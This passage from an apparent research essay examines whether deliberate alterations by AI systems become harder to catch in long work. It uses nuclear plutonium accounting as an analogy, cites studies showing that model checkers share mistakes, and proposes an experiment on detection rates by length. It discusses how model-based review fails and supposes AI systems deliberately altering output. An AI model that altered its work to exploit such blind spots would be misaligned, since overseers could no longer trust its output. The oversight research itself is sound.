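*On the effect of systematic errors in near real time accountancy* reports a similar limit for tests that inspectors repeat over time. If the inspectors don't know the typical size of the systematic errors, and those errors vary at least as much as the random ones, the average wait for an alarm tends towards infinity.

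Lyman, a Union of Concerned Scientists critic of plutonium safeguards, gives the example of a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai-mura, where the unexplained difference had grown to about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck in the equipment, but its instruments were too biased and imprecise to rule out a diversion of 8 kilograms. Dismantling and replacing equipment cost $100 million and brought the difference below 10 kilograms.

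Accounting can still find a steady loss eventually. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The accounts showed signs of the loss before any safety instrument did, but only about eight months after the leak began.

In AI-written work, a model that consistently makes repair estimates too high is the nearest equivalent of a miscalibrated scale. A reviewer could detect the bias from a large enough total, but couldn't tell from that total whether the model's usual behavior or an alteration had caused it.

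### Checkers that resemble the author

Newer studies add to the already strong evidence that models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images together carried less information than three independent models would. The average correlation between their results was 0.67 within a model family and still 0.53 between families.

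Better models may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the two kinds of AI judge still made correlated errors after a switch to each vendor's more capable version.

The legal test looks less discouraging if the checker investigates disagreements between models instead of taking a majority vote. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7 per cent, and in about nine out of ten of those cases at least one model was right. But the checker would also have to investigate every question where a model disagreed with a correct majority.

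These studies measured accidental mistakes, and none found that blind spots grow with the length of the work. Length matters mainly because people who can't keep up with the output hand the reading to models. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher saying there is "really no choice" but to have another copy of the same model read the first one's output. In that case the two premises reinforce each other, though checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as checks against totals and source records, are unaffected.

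### The missing measurement

Most of the evidence for the five premises comes from studies of comments on code, the behaviour of drunk drivers and models' accidental mistakes, rather than deliberate alterations by AI systems. The idea that the effects in these studies combine to make evasion easier in longer artifacts is an extrapolation.

The closest direct measurement comes from the FIND benchmark, in which GPT-5's detection rate for inconsistencies in documents fell by 2.6 percentage points for every extra 10,000 tokens. But experts had inserted those inconsistencies, and Bun's million lines of Rust are far longer than anything GPT-5 read in that test. At that length, the same linear decline would put the detection rate below zero, so the trend can't continue unchanged.

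No one has yet measured how detection changes with length when current models make the alterations deliberately. Researchers could have a model produce artifacts of several lengths from similar requests, with and without an instructed alteration of the same effect size, and then have people, models and ordinary software check them. They would need nearly 400 altered artifacts of each length to reliably distinguish a 60 per cent detection rate from a 50 per cent one, which helps explain why nobody has done this with very long artifacts.

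The test would also have to vary how much time reviewers get. If detection rates fell as artifacts got longer when review time was fixed, but not when it grew with length, giving reviewers more time would solve the problem. If detection rates fell in both cases, longer artifacts would be harder to check even for reviewers with enough time to read them.
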